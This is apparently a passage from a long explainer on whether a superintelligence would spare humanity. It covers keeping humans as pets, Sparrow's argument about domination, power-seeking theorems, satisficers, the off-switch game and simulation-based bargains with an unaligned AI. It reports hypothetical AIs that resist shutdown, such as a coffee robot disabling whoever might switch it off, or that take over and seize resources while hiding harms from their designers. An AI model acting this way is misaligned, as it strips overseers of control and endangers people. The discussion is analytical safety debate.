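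### Four ways of keeping people

Keeping humans as "pets" can refer to arrangements that have little in common except that some humans survive. The superintelligence would have different motives in each and would keep very different numbers of people alive.

| Arrangement | What the AI wants | How many people it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Companions | Human company | From a handful to more than are alive today |
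| Preserved population | The continued existence of the species | A few hundred to a few thousand |
| Specimens | Knowledge, or a record of its past | A few thousand, or none if records are enough |
| Managed reserve | People living more or less as they choose | Up to everyone |

The number of humans kept as pets would depend on how many AIs wanted one. A single AI that liked conversation might keep a village of people. If there were a trillion separate AIs and one in a hundred kept a human, they would keep ten billion people, more than are alive today. Human affection has increased the number of dogs, which outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one, although most dogs roam freely and have no real owner.

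An AI that valued the species rather than its members could keep very few of them. Zookeepers plan for this with a formula for the share of genetic variation that a population still has after t generations, where N is the number of animals that breed:

(1 − 1/2N)ᵗ

If 50 people had children in each generation, about 37% of the genetic variation would be left after 100 generations, or some 2,500 years. With 500, about 90% would be left. A population of 2,000, counting children and old people, would be enough to supply those 500 parents, and an AI that could store embryos or write DNA would need fewer. The AI would have no use for the rest of the world's roughly 8 billion people, so a person's own chance of surviving could be far lower than humanity's.

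Specimens would be worse off still, because the AI might not need them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious the way we are. They point out in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a chess program wins without feeling determined, and an AI might likewise learn about the world without finding anything fascinating. If it wanted a record of its history, it could preserve our brains or write down how our atoms were arranged. It might run copies of us occasionally, or sell the record to aliens who wanted a zoo.

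A managed reserve is the only one of these arrangements that could easily include everyone, because the AI's motive would be to let people live their lives. The AI would still need to stop them from building a rival AI, and perhaps from killing each other. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that separates people for their own safety and gives each a ration of energy. They call a small world of happy humans a terrarium, and think even this is unlikely. They would also consider it a tragedy, because humanity could otherwise have filled the stars with life.

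The manager of a reserve may also have to limit births. A population that grew by 1% a year would double every 70 years and be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 years. Rangers at Kruger National Park in South Africa, whose job was to protect wildlife, shot many thousands of elephants between the 1960s and the 1990s to keep the herd at around 7,000. People might never reach such a limit, since birth rates are falling in most countries. But the manager would choose the limit and decide what to do about anyone who ignored it.

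### What owners do to the animals they love

Owners decide where their pets live, what they eat and whether they breed. In the United States, vets neuter most pet dogs and cats. Animal shelters there still kill hundreds of thousands of animals a year, mainly because nobody wants them, and dog owners usually feel sad about this at most. Dogs probably have the best relationship with humans of any species, but people usually kill a dog that badly injures a child.

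Some of this harshness comes from limits on what owners can do rather than a lack of affection. We can't explain contraception to a dog or ask a cat whether it would rather die than have another operation. American shelters killed more than ten million animals a year in the 1970s, and the number has fallen enormously as people have neutered more pets and adopted more strays. An AI could talk to us and would have enough room to house us. It could offer reversible contraception and let people choose when to die. These differences weaken the argument that humans would make unhappy pets because many dogs are unhappy.

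Affection can also harm pets. People love the flat faces and big heads of French bulldogs, so breeders have exaggerated both, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe. Vets deliver most of their litters by caesarean because the puppies' heads are too large. A superintelligence that was fond of humans in the same way could change us much faster and further, and we don't know which of our features it would find charming.

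Domestication also changed how dogs behave. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that breeders selected against aggression, and that people kill dogs that attack humans or at least stop them from breeding. It argues from this that creatures needn't become selfish when someone else controls which of them reproduce. This is comforting if humans are the breeders, but in the pet scenario the AI would be the breeder and humans would become meek.

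The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev showed how quickly selective breeding can make animals tame. Starting in 1959, he bred silver foxes from a fur farm, choosing only the tamest in each generation. By the tenth generation, almost a fifth of the cubs were eager for human company, whining for attention and licking their keepers like puppies.

A rough calculation shows how long the same process might take in humans. Suppose 40% of the variation in docility passes from parents to children, and the AI lets only the most docile fifth of people have any. That fifth is on average 1.4 standard deviations more docile than the whole population, so each generation would be more docile than the last by:

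0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56 standard deviations

After four generations of selective breeding for docility, or about a century, the average person would be as docile as the meekest one in eighty people today, if the effect didn't weaken along the way. The AI could do this without violence by paying some people to have children and others not to, or by quietly choosing among embryos at fertility clinics.

Dogs also lost some of their independence. Their brains are smaller than those of wolves of the same size, and they tend to give up on problems that wolves keep working at. In a study published in 2015 by the animal behaviour researcher Monique Udell, wolves that were used to people opened a puzzle box containing food about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for dogs. Humans could become dependent without selective breeding. If an AI grew the food, ran the hospitals and settled every quarrel, people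 might forget how to do these things within two or three generations, just as most people no longer know how to make a stone axe.

### Sparrow's argument that a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that we shouldn't want to be the pets of even a perfectly kind superintelligence, because we wouldn't be free. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. Pettit thinks being free takes more than being left to do what you want, which many people consider enough and philosophers call negative liberty, because a slave with an easygoing master may do as he likes all day and still not be free.

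In Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the will of whoever is interfering, and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected as those people see them. A tax collector in a well-run democracy interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because you can challenge the tax in public and in court, and if enough citizens remain unconvinced, they can remove the government.

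Sparrow applies this to a series of increasingly friendly AIs. An AI that interfered only for our own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. One that asked us what we wanted and did it would be better, but we couldn't remove it if it stopped listening. He argues that even an AI certain never to want to harm us would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. In the earlier formula, people aren't free at any value of w if they can't stop the AI from acting on a different value.

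Sparrow thinks we would be free only if the AI were unable to act against our interests. Presumably, it would have to be designed so that it could not want to. He doubts that such a machine would be a genuine agent, or that we could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives unchangeable would also make any mistake in them permanent.

Sparrow also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Citizens can do this even if one is much richer than the other. People living under a superintelligence would have good reason to flatter it, much as dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans without wondering how it might react. Sparrow concludes that research that could lead to superintelligence should stop. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets,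 but says we should see this as a threat rather than a promise.

### Whether being well looked after matters more

One reply is that welfare matters more than freedom from domination. About 60 million people die each year, many of them after long illnesses. If a friendly superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, many people would accept a master in return. Some would find it strange to let millions die so that the survivors could remain free of one. People already give up much of their freedom for far smaller benefits when they join an army or take a job with a bad-tempered boss.

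*If you're not supposed to end up as a pet*, a forum post, goes further and questions whether human values rule out being a pet at all. If our values come from evolution, the post argues, an aversion to being a pet would have had to help our ancestors reproduce, and none of them ever had the chance to be the pet of an AI. This isn't very convincing. Our ancestors were often at the mercy of stronger people, who took their food and killed their children, so a general dislike of being in someone's power could easily have been useful. Wherever that dislike came from, people clearly have it now, since enslaved people ran away from lenient masters as well as cruel ones.

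The reply about welfare is right if the only alternative is death. Once a superintelligence has taken over, it would be absurd to refuse a comfortable life because the AI could take it away. But Sparrow is mainly asking whether to build the AI, and if we don't, we go on roughly as we are. People who take a job can also leave it, but humans who became pets couldn't go back to living independently.

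If we care about our welfare, we have reason to want some control over the AI, because it could change its mind about us. If the chance of that were 1% each year, we would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. If it were 0.1% each year, we would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the AI bred people to enjoy captivity, they would score very well on any measure of happiness, which suggests that happiness isn't all we care about.

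### Powers that people already can't check

People already live under powers they can do nothing about. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and most of the people it might kill have no vote in American elections. Small children depend completely on their parents. For most of history nearly everyone lived under some kind of king or lord, and many had good lives. If domination were as disastrous as Sparrow suggests, it would be hard to explain why anyone thinks those lives were worth living.

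Sparrow could accept all of this. He says that many women and employees know what it is like to live at someone else's whim, and he takes their experience as evidence that domination is bad. Likewise, the existence of nuclear arsenals is not a good argument for building more of them. Children grow up, and courts can take them away from violent parents. Even the worst tyrant needs soldiers to obey him and peasants to bring in the harvest, so he has to worry about what happens if everyone stops cooperating. A superintelligence with its own robots wouldn't need human cooperation.

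Defenders of negative liberty, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, have a better version of the objection. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, then the other people in your town dominate you, since they could band together to enslave you. Pettit's supporters can answer that this is extremely unlikely and that legal authorities would try to stop it. But if they rely on how unlikely it is, then an AI that is almost certain never to harm us shouldn't count as dominating us either. This seriously weakens Sparrow's claim that a guarantee of friendliness would make no difference to our freedom. It weakens his practical point less, because nobody knows how to produce such a guarantee, and people living under a superintelligence would have no way to check it.

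### Whether an AI could tie its own hands

An AI that wanted people to be free could limit its own power by giving them a working off switch, or by dividing its powers among several AIs that monitored one another. If this worked, it would fully answer Sparrow, because people would have the check that he says they lack.

Dividing power among several AIs helps only if they fail independently. Suppose there are five, any three can overrule the other two, and each has a 10% chance of turning against people. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three turn is just under 1%. If the five are copies of the same program and tend to turn together, the chance is close to 10%, so having five is barely safer than having one.

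The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed institutions that would let humans and AIs make contracts that both could rely on. In his interview with Wiblin, he also recommends paying AIs for their work and training them to avoid risk. Like Salib and Goldstein's proposal, such institutions would mostly help while each side can still hurt the other. Once humans could no longer hurt the AI, it would keep its promises only if it wanted to, which is the situation Sparrow objects to. To bind itself, the AI would have to give up enough power that someone else could stop it.

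It also matters who that somebody is. Most countries have laws against cruelty to animals. A man who beats his dog may go to prison, and many dogs are better off because of these laws. But humans wrote the laws, decide when to enforce them, and could repeal them without dogs having any say. A society of AIs might similarly protect people from any one AI that mistreated them, while leaving them entirely in the power of AIs as a group. To be free in Pettit's sense, people would have to be able to bring a case against an AI themselves, and to win it even if every AI wanted them to lose.

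## The case that a superintelligence would not want everything

If a superintelligence never wanted what people had, they would have much less need of courts, trade or an affectionate owner to protect them. Those who fear that it would take the Earth apart, or heat it until everyone died, assume that it would keep seeking more matter and energy. Some critics argue that rationality alone doesn't lead an agent to do this. Others think that an AI's goals might be easy to satisfy, that a very intelligent machine would see that killing people was wrong, or that engineers could build one that restrains itself.

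### What follows from rationality alone

Bostrom observes that more resources would help with many goals, and infers that many agents would probably seek them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means for something to promote a goal.

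To find out what rationality does imply, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much Sia likes it. The expected score is the same for every world, the actual score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it, and knowing one score doesn't help us predict the others. Sia then takes the action with the highest expected score. Gallow proves that, for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, an AI that loves calculating pi might not want to stop calculating to collect our atoms.

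Gallow finds that when Sia has more than two options or makes a series of choices, she would lean towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. For example, suppose someone offers her ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If her scores for the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, there is only a one in ten chance that she likes the first prize best, so she will probably wait.

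None of these is a bias towards gathering resources, or even staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. With a limit of ten rounds, she could follow eleven plans, and only one of them takes the safe option straight away. An agent with a bias towards having more choices would therefore tend to pull the trigger. Gallow adds that other people tend to force decisions on us, so a world without humans might give Sia fewer choices.

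Gallow's result depends on Sia valuing each possible world independently of the others. The agent with the workshop and the garden prefers 115 paperclips to 100 whatever happens to the garden, but Sia might prefer 100 to 115 and 114 to both, because her scores follow no pattern. Hardly anyone expects developers to build such an AI. They usually reward AIs for getting more of something, such as correct answers, and extra resources often help with goals of that kind. Gallow says we need empirical work on what future AIs are likely to want. He has shown that rationality alone doesn't make an AI dangerous, but it still might when combined with the way AIs are ordinarily trained.

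Truly random desires would be bad for us anyway. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and very few arrangements of the Earth's matter provide them. An AI that could choose any arrangement, and had no particular preference for the ones that suit us, would almost never pick one with people in it.

### What Turner and colleagues prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) reach a more worrying result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a limited number of states, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible policy, or rule for what to do in every state. They define the agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged across many different goals.

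Suppose an agent is at a junction. If it turns left, it enters a state whose only successor is itself, because someone has switched the agent off for good. If it turns right, it can go to any one of three states and stay there. Give each of the four final states a random reward between 0 and 1, and suppose that only the long run matters. The agent would get 1/2 on average from being off. On the right it could choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. The best of all four states is also on the right three times out of four. More generally, if there are n states on the right:

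chance that turning right is best = n / (n + 1)

With nine states on the right, the chance is 90%, and with 99 it is 99%.

The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be random. Suppose there are only two states on the right, and the agent gets 5 for being off, 3 for the first state and 1 for the second. This agent will switch itself off. But there are six ways to distribute those three rewards among the three states, and in four of them the 5 is on the right. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one side offers a copy of everything on the other side and possibly more, then for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour that side as favour the other.

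"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an example, keeping the maze and the ghosts but changing what the player gets rewards for. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most reward functions make it best not to die at once, even if the agent has no survival instinct.

### What the theorem leaves open about trained systems

Real AIs don't follow the best possible policy, and they rarely know everything about their surroundings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many agents that are less than optimal. The extended result depends on whether changing something like the reward would redirect the agent's choices. An agent that picks at random among the outcomes it considers good enough would still turn right at the junction three times out of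 four, because three of the four states are there. Turner has since said that he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, though he still likes the theorems.

Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking over the world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that to show AIs are likely to cause a catastrophe, someone would have to show that they would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

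This is a good objection to the idea that every capable AI would seize power, but it doesn't help if the AI is indifferent to people (a w of zero), because such an AI has no scruples about us like those that stop Thorstad from robbing the bank.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a thousand states called Dreamland, which the AI can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. There are still only three states on the right, so the same calculation now gives a 99.7% chance that turning left is best. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make AIs safe. But a clever AI might see that the dream states are much the same, in which case the prediction is wrong and the number of states was never a good guide to what the AI would do.

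The Dreamland example undermines the theorem but not the older, informal argument. An AI that wants paperclips will avoid Dreamland because it can't make any there, no matter how many sheep it can count.

Treating all shuffles of an agent's values as equally likely also ignores how the agent came to have its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled his values among those four outcomes, three-quarters of the shuffles would make him prefer a crime, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out as he did. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and an AI's training would too. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

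Thorstad thinks training could work well enough even if it were far from perfect. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad suggested this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives. The answer is evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by a badly worded request. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had real power, since training can reward an AI for giving the right answer whether or not it cares about saving lives.

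### Goals that an AI could satisfy

An AI that was indifferent to humans might still leave them alone if it didn't want very much. Let E be the amount of energy it controls, and suppose its goal gives it a score of:

U = min(E, 100)

The score rises by one for each unit of energy up to 100 and then stops. The 101st unit adds nothing to the score, so the AI has no reason to take it from us or to leave it, and the slightest concern for people would be enough to make the AI leave it. In the earlier formula, G would be the same whether or not the AI took the Earth, so any w above zero would be enough to save us, even if it were far too small to make the AI give up a single star that it wanted.

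A goal can have an upper limit and still never be satisfied. Suppose the score is instead:

U = E / (E + 100)

This score never reaches 1, but it always increases with E. When the AI has 10,000 units of energy, its score is about 0.99, and another unit adds only about a millionth. An indifferent AI would still take that unit if doing so had no downside. Its score would have to stop rising, not just slow down, to guarantee that it leaves our energy alone.

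The point at which the AI would stop wanting more also matters. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 3,000 times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. An AI that wanted that much energy and used it here would kill everyone long before it was satisfied. For humans to survive, the AI would have to want far less than that or do most of its work in space.

Goals can also be local, meaning they concern only a certain place or period. An AI that cared only about winning a chess game in the next hour would gain nothing from a distant galaxy, because it couldn't get there in time. But it might use everything it could reach in that hour.

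In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips keeps checking them because it can never be completely sure it has succeeded. One solution is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan with a high enough expected score and then stops looking. If its threshold were 99 out of 100, a plan with a 99.9% chance of success would be enough, and it would not need to turn the Earth into machines for counting paperclips.

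### Why Yudkowsky still expects an AI to take everything

Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer might build a maximiser, an agent that always tries to get the highest possible score. Similarly, the laziest thing a very lazy person could do might be to create hard-working genies to serve him. A satisficer has no special preference for such a plan, but it has no reason to reject it. Suppose that one in every 1,000 plans it considers good enough involves building a maximiser, and that it picks among them at random. The chance that it picks such a plan is 0.1% for one decision, but about 95% over 3,000 decisions. Designers could reduce the risk by making the AI prefer plans that change very little, but they would first have to define what counts as a change.

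Yudkowsky also argues that if training gave an AI a hundred separate desires, and it could easily satisfy 99 of them but never the last, that last desire would determine what it did with the rest of the universe. If each desire had an independent 2% chance of being unlimited, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was. He thinks unlimited desires are likely because it is simpler for an AI to have preferences about everything it knows of than to have extra machinery that limits them in space, time and effort.

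This is very similar to Christiano's argument that an AI with many preferences would probably care about humans at least slightly. Both could be right, since an AI with one unlimited desire and one slight concern for people might take nearly all the galaxies and leave us the Earth. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if unlimited desires are fairly common and concern for people is very rare, and nobody has a good estimate of either. His point about simplicity is also uncertain. Developers mostly train AIs on tasks that end, so an AI might learn a wish to finish the present task just as easily as a wish about the whole universe.

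Yudkowsky's reply about developers is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the details of an AI's mind. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Easygoing AIs are less useful for curing cancer than AIs that keep trying, so companies would keep building the persistent ones. If twenty developers each had a 90% chance of building an easygoing superintelligence, the chance that all twenty would do so is only 12%. The easygoing ones might stop the others, but only if they cared enough to try.

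He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without anything like human passion. It does so because it searches for moves that lead to a win. Someone could write a version that let you have a pawn once a win was certain, but that version wouldn't be any simpler.

Stockfish also shows that an AI can pursue a goal relentlessly without trying to acquire everything. It has never tried to get a faster computer, because its goal and knowledge are limited to the chessboard. This is less reassuring about an AI that has to understand the world to do its job. An AI asked to cure ageing could work out that more computers would help, and might know how to get them.

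The fact that many clever people seem content with a house and a garden doesn't prove much about whether a superintelligence would want everything, because, as Yudkowsky points out, those people have never had the option of taking the universe.

### Whether a superintelligence would see that it was wrong

An AI that began with a greedy goal might reflect on it and decide it wasn't worth pursuing. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding the means to a given end. But they think AIs could surpass us and escape our control only if they had general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. An AI capable enough to defeat us might therefore also be able to question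 a foolish goal and drop it.

A machine able to outwit humanity would have to be able to think about goals, including its own, but it could judge them by the goals it already had. If a paperclip maximiser asked itself whether to go on wanting paperclips, it would look for the answer that led to the most paperclips. It could understand every argument against its goal without changing it, just as a historian can understand the case for human sacrifice without being tempted to act on it. The abilities it would need to take over, such as persuasion, engineering and military planning, also consist largely of finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon are right that "intelligence" is ambiguous, but the argument for danger seems to work with the narrower sense.

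Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. An AI could therefore change its goals after a moral insight without necessarily being irrational, but this gives us little reason to expect it to. Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards keeping them in many simple decisions, and an AI that revised its goals might do so in any direction.

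Human history gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes people more moral. Some people have given up meat or freed their slaves because of an argument. But eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. When people change their minds for moral reasons, they usually draw on sympathies they already had, which an AI might lack.

For moral insight to save us, moral truths would have to exist, the AI would have to discover them, they would have to motivate it, and they would have to forbid killing us. If each condition had a 60% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 13%. In a 2020 survey, roughly 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral facts, but they disagree much more about whether knowing such a fact must motivate anyone. If the AI decided that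 classical utilitarianism was true, it might conclude that it ought to turn us into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

### Whether intelligence comes with a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with Bostrom that being clever is different from wanting something, but he thinks this makes AI less frightening. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people wrongly associate intelligence with a lust for power because humans happen to have both, having evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. He sees no reason an AI designed by engineers would want to conquer anyone. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, writing that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do.

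Turner and colleagues list Pinker and LeCun among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines as if they were human. Pinker and LeCun are probably right that an AI wouldn't inherit an ape's ambitions, but a builder can dig through an ants' nest without wanting to dominate the ants. Turner and colleagues' theorem is partly an answer to this suspicion. The agent at the junction avoids being switched off because of what lies to its right, and it would do so even if it had no instincts.

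In a public debate on Facebook in 2019, Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In the example, there is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. Pressing the button raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the best plan includes doing so. LeCun replied that this would matter only if people clever enough to build a superintelligence were stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards.

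LeCun's answer is reasonable for a coffee robot, because its designers could easily penalise it for hurting people. He would like to build AIs that can only act within guardrails of this kind, and in 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important. But his answer shifts the disagreement from what intelligence is like to whether engineers could get the safeguards right. Rules about how much sunlight an AI may collect, or how much it may warm the sea, are harder to write than a rule against disabling people, because they have to cover harms that build up slowly and that no single action causes. If the designers missed one of these harms, an indifferent AI would have no reason to tell them.

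### A humble superintelligence

In the blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes a different safeguard, which is to design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. He wrote the post while reading Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he agrees with them that a superintelligence might well cause human extinction. But he doesn't think extinction is nearly certain, partly because people could design the AI this way and partly because it might itself preserve much of what is valuable in humanity.

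He calls a superintelligence humble if it takes seriously the chance that it is wrong. A professor who knows far more about Kant than her students can still accept that one of them may be right about a passage, even if she could easily win the argument. It may help her to imagine an equally expert colleague who disagrees, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagrees. A cautious AI would avoid disruption, try things on a small scale and wait to see how people reacted. A multilateral one would seek the agreement of people and other AIs before acting, without manipulating them.

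Schwitzgebel thinks that many theories of ethics and decision-making implicitly let each agent decide for the whole world. If one agent is enough to bring something about, it can happen even when 99% of agents think it is a mistake. An AI that waited for others to agree would avoid this. He compares this restraint to the conservatism of Edmund Burke, who preferred gradual change because old institutions had lasted and nobody could foresee the effects of abolishing them.

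An AI that is unsure what is good for people might consult them before acting. Suppose it wants to do what is good for them and has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it asks first, and people allow the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad, the expected value is 6. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) to show that an AI unsure of what people want could have a reason to let them switch it off.

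That reason gets weaker as the AI learns more. If it became 99% sure that the plan was good, going ahead would be worth 9.8 and asking would be worth 9.9. If people also blocked good plans by mistake 2% of the time, asking would be worth 9.7, and the AI would do better to go ahead without asking. A superintelligence would usually be more confident than we were, and often rightly. Schwitzgebel's caution and multilateralism would therefore have to be commitments that didn't depend on the AI's doubts.

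The calculation also assumes that the AI wants what is good for people. A paperclip maximiser could be extremely humble about physics and about how best to make paperclips, yet have no doubts about us that it could resolve by asking. It would be indifferent to our welfare rather than mistaken about it, so humility, which corrects mistaken beliefs, would not make it care.

Schwitzgebel's last comparison is with Daoism. A Daoist superintelligence might see humans as a nature lover sees wild animals, and let them live as they liked without exploiting them or trying to improve them. Jared Harris, a reader commenting on the post, thought such a superintelligence could easily end up preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the people who were part of it, or managing them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

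Harris preferred the version in which the AI has to talk to people and take their objections seriously. This would protect us better, but it would also make the AI slow, and developers who wanted quick results might not choose it. An AI that never acted without agreement could also have trouble with a rival that had no such rule. If the rival were covering the Earth with solar panels, the AI would have to get permission from everyone, including the rival, before stopping it.

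## Whether aliens or simulators might pay for human survival

An AI that wanted everything and didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else paid it to. A payment raises G in the earlier formula, so it can work even if w is zero. In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt mentions two kinds of possible payer, aliens the AI meets in space and civilisations it can never meet. He thinks some powerful beings somewhere very likely care about things like human survival. They might not have to pay much, since sparing us would use so little of the AI's resources.

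### Selling humans to aliens

An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who valued humans out of kindness or curiosity, and it would then profit from having some humans to sell. Nate Soares accepts this possibility in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), though the essay rejects most hopes of this kind. He suggests that an AI might scan our brains before killing us, and that friendly aliens might later buy the scans and give us somewhere to live.

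Trade of this kind gives the AI a better reason to store people than to leave them alive. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 1% chance of ever meeting a buyer. If keeping people as uploads takes a trillionth of its resources, as Greenblatt suggests it might, the buyer would have to offer the equivalent of more than a ten-billionth of the AI's resources in return. If keeping the Earth liveable delays the AI by a month, the buyer would have to offer about one part in 600 million, or 17 times as much. Aliens who were satisfied with uploads would have no reason to offer the extra.

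The AI might also have to wait a long time for payment. David Matolcsi estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken the Earth. Even if they and the AI set out towards each other now at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by one part in a million per year would treat a payment that far away as almost worthless.

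A reader who commented on Redwood Research's notes gave a 5–10% chance that an AI would care about our survival because of aliens. He thought the aliens would need more than ordinary kindness. They would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for our extinction. The AI would also presumably sell us to whoever offered the most, and that buyer might not want us for our own good. Soares expects the result to be strange rather than nice if anyone does buy us.

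### Sparing humans in case the world is a test

An AI might also spare people because it suspects its world is a simulation and someone is watching what it does. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. Bostrom briefly discusses a version of it in *Superintelligence* and calls it "anthropic capture".

Matolcsi imagines a civilisation like ours that succeeds in giving its superintelligence the goals it intended, then settles a large part of the universe. It spends a little of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build AI, and in some of these simulations the AI takes over. The civilisation tests whether that AI stops anyone from building a rival, otherwise leaves people free on Earth, and rewrites its own code to keep doing this for at least a billion years. If the AI passes, the civilisation reveals itself and gives it ten planets in the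 real universe. An AI that fails gets at most a server to run on.

An AI that took over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing whether its world was real. If it bound itself to spare people, it could still conquer everything else. It would gradually become confident that it wasn't in a simulation, since few simulators would bother to model whole galaxies, but by then it could no longer undo its commitment to spare us.

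Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation, R the reward for passing, and C what it would lose by sparing people if the world were real. It does better by sparing them if:

p × R > (1 − p) × C

If sparing us loses the AI one planet and the reward is ten, p has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%. But Matolcsi recognises that the AI might lose far more than a planet, because protecting the Earth could delay its expansion. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach, after allowing for aliens who might take some of the space first. Ten planets would be far too little to make up for that, but with a reward of a ten-millionth of the reachable universe, the AI would again need only about a 9% chance of being in a simulation.

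### Soares's objections to the test

Soares's essay, published two years before Matolcsi's, criticises cruder versions of the plan. In one, developers train an AI in more and more realistic simulations until it can never be sure that it has left them. Soares thinks the AI could tell, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation we could run. For example, it might factor very large numbers, or check whether a stock market responded to its trades as a market of billions of real people would. Matolcsi agrees that we couldn't fool a superintelligence. His plan relies on a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies testing an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, that civilisation could use real planets with fake stars around them.

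The AI has to bind itself while it is still too weak to tell whether it is in a simulation. To do so, it must reliably change its own goals, which its makers had just failed to do. Matolcsi replies that the AI would have to solve this problem anyway before it could safely build smarter successors.

Soares also sees no particular reason to think that simulators would reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the most obvious candidates for simulators are the descendants of people like us, who would have a special interest in this moment of history. That is a reasonable first guess, though he admits that an AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it would ignore them all.

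A third objection is that a plan to make simulated AIs suffer unless they obey is a threat. Soares argues that a sensible agent ignores threats, because giving in attracts more of them. Matolcsi's plan largely avoids this objection by offering a reward and letting even an AI that refuses keep running, so the AI should be glad the civilisation created it.

The offer also has to specify what the AI should do, and Soares doubts that we could describe what we want to an alien mind. As with an AI's slight concern for humans, this matters less if we only want the AI to leave us alone. The AI would only have to predict what would earn the reward, much as it had to during training. Matolcsi has published his own prices as guidance. He would pay ten planets for leaving humanity in peace, minus something for each person the AI killed while taking over. He would pay two planets if it left only a small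 population alive and free, or kept everyone as conscious uploads.

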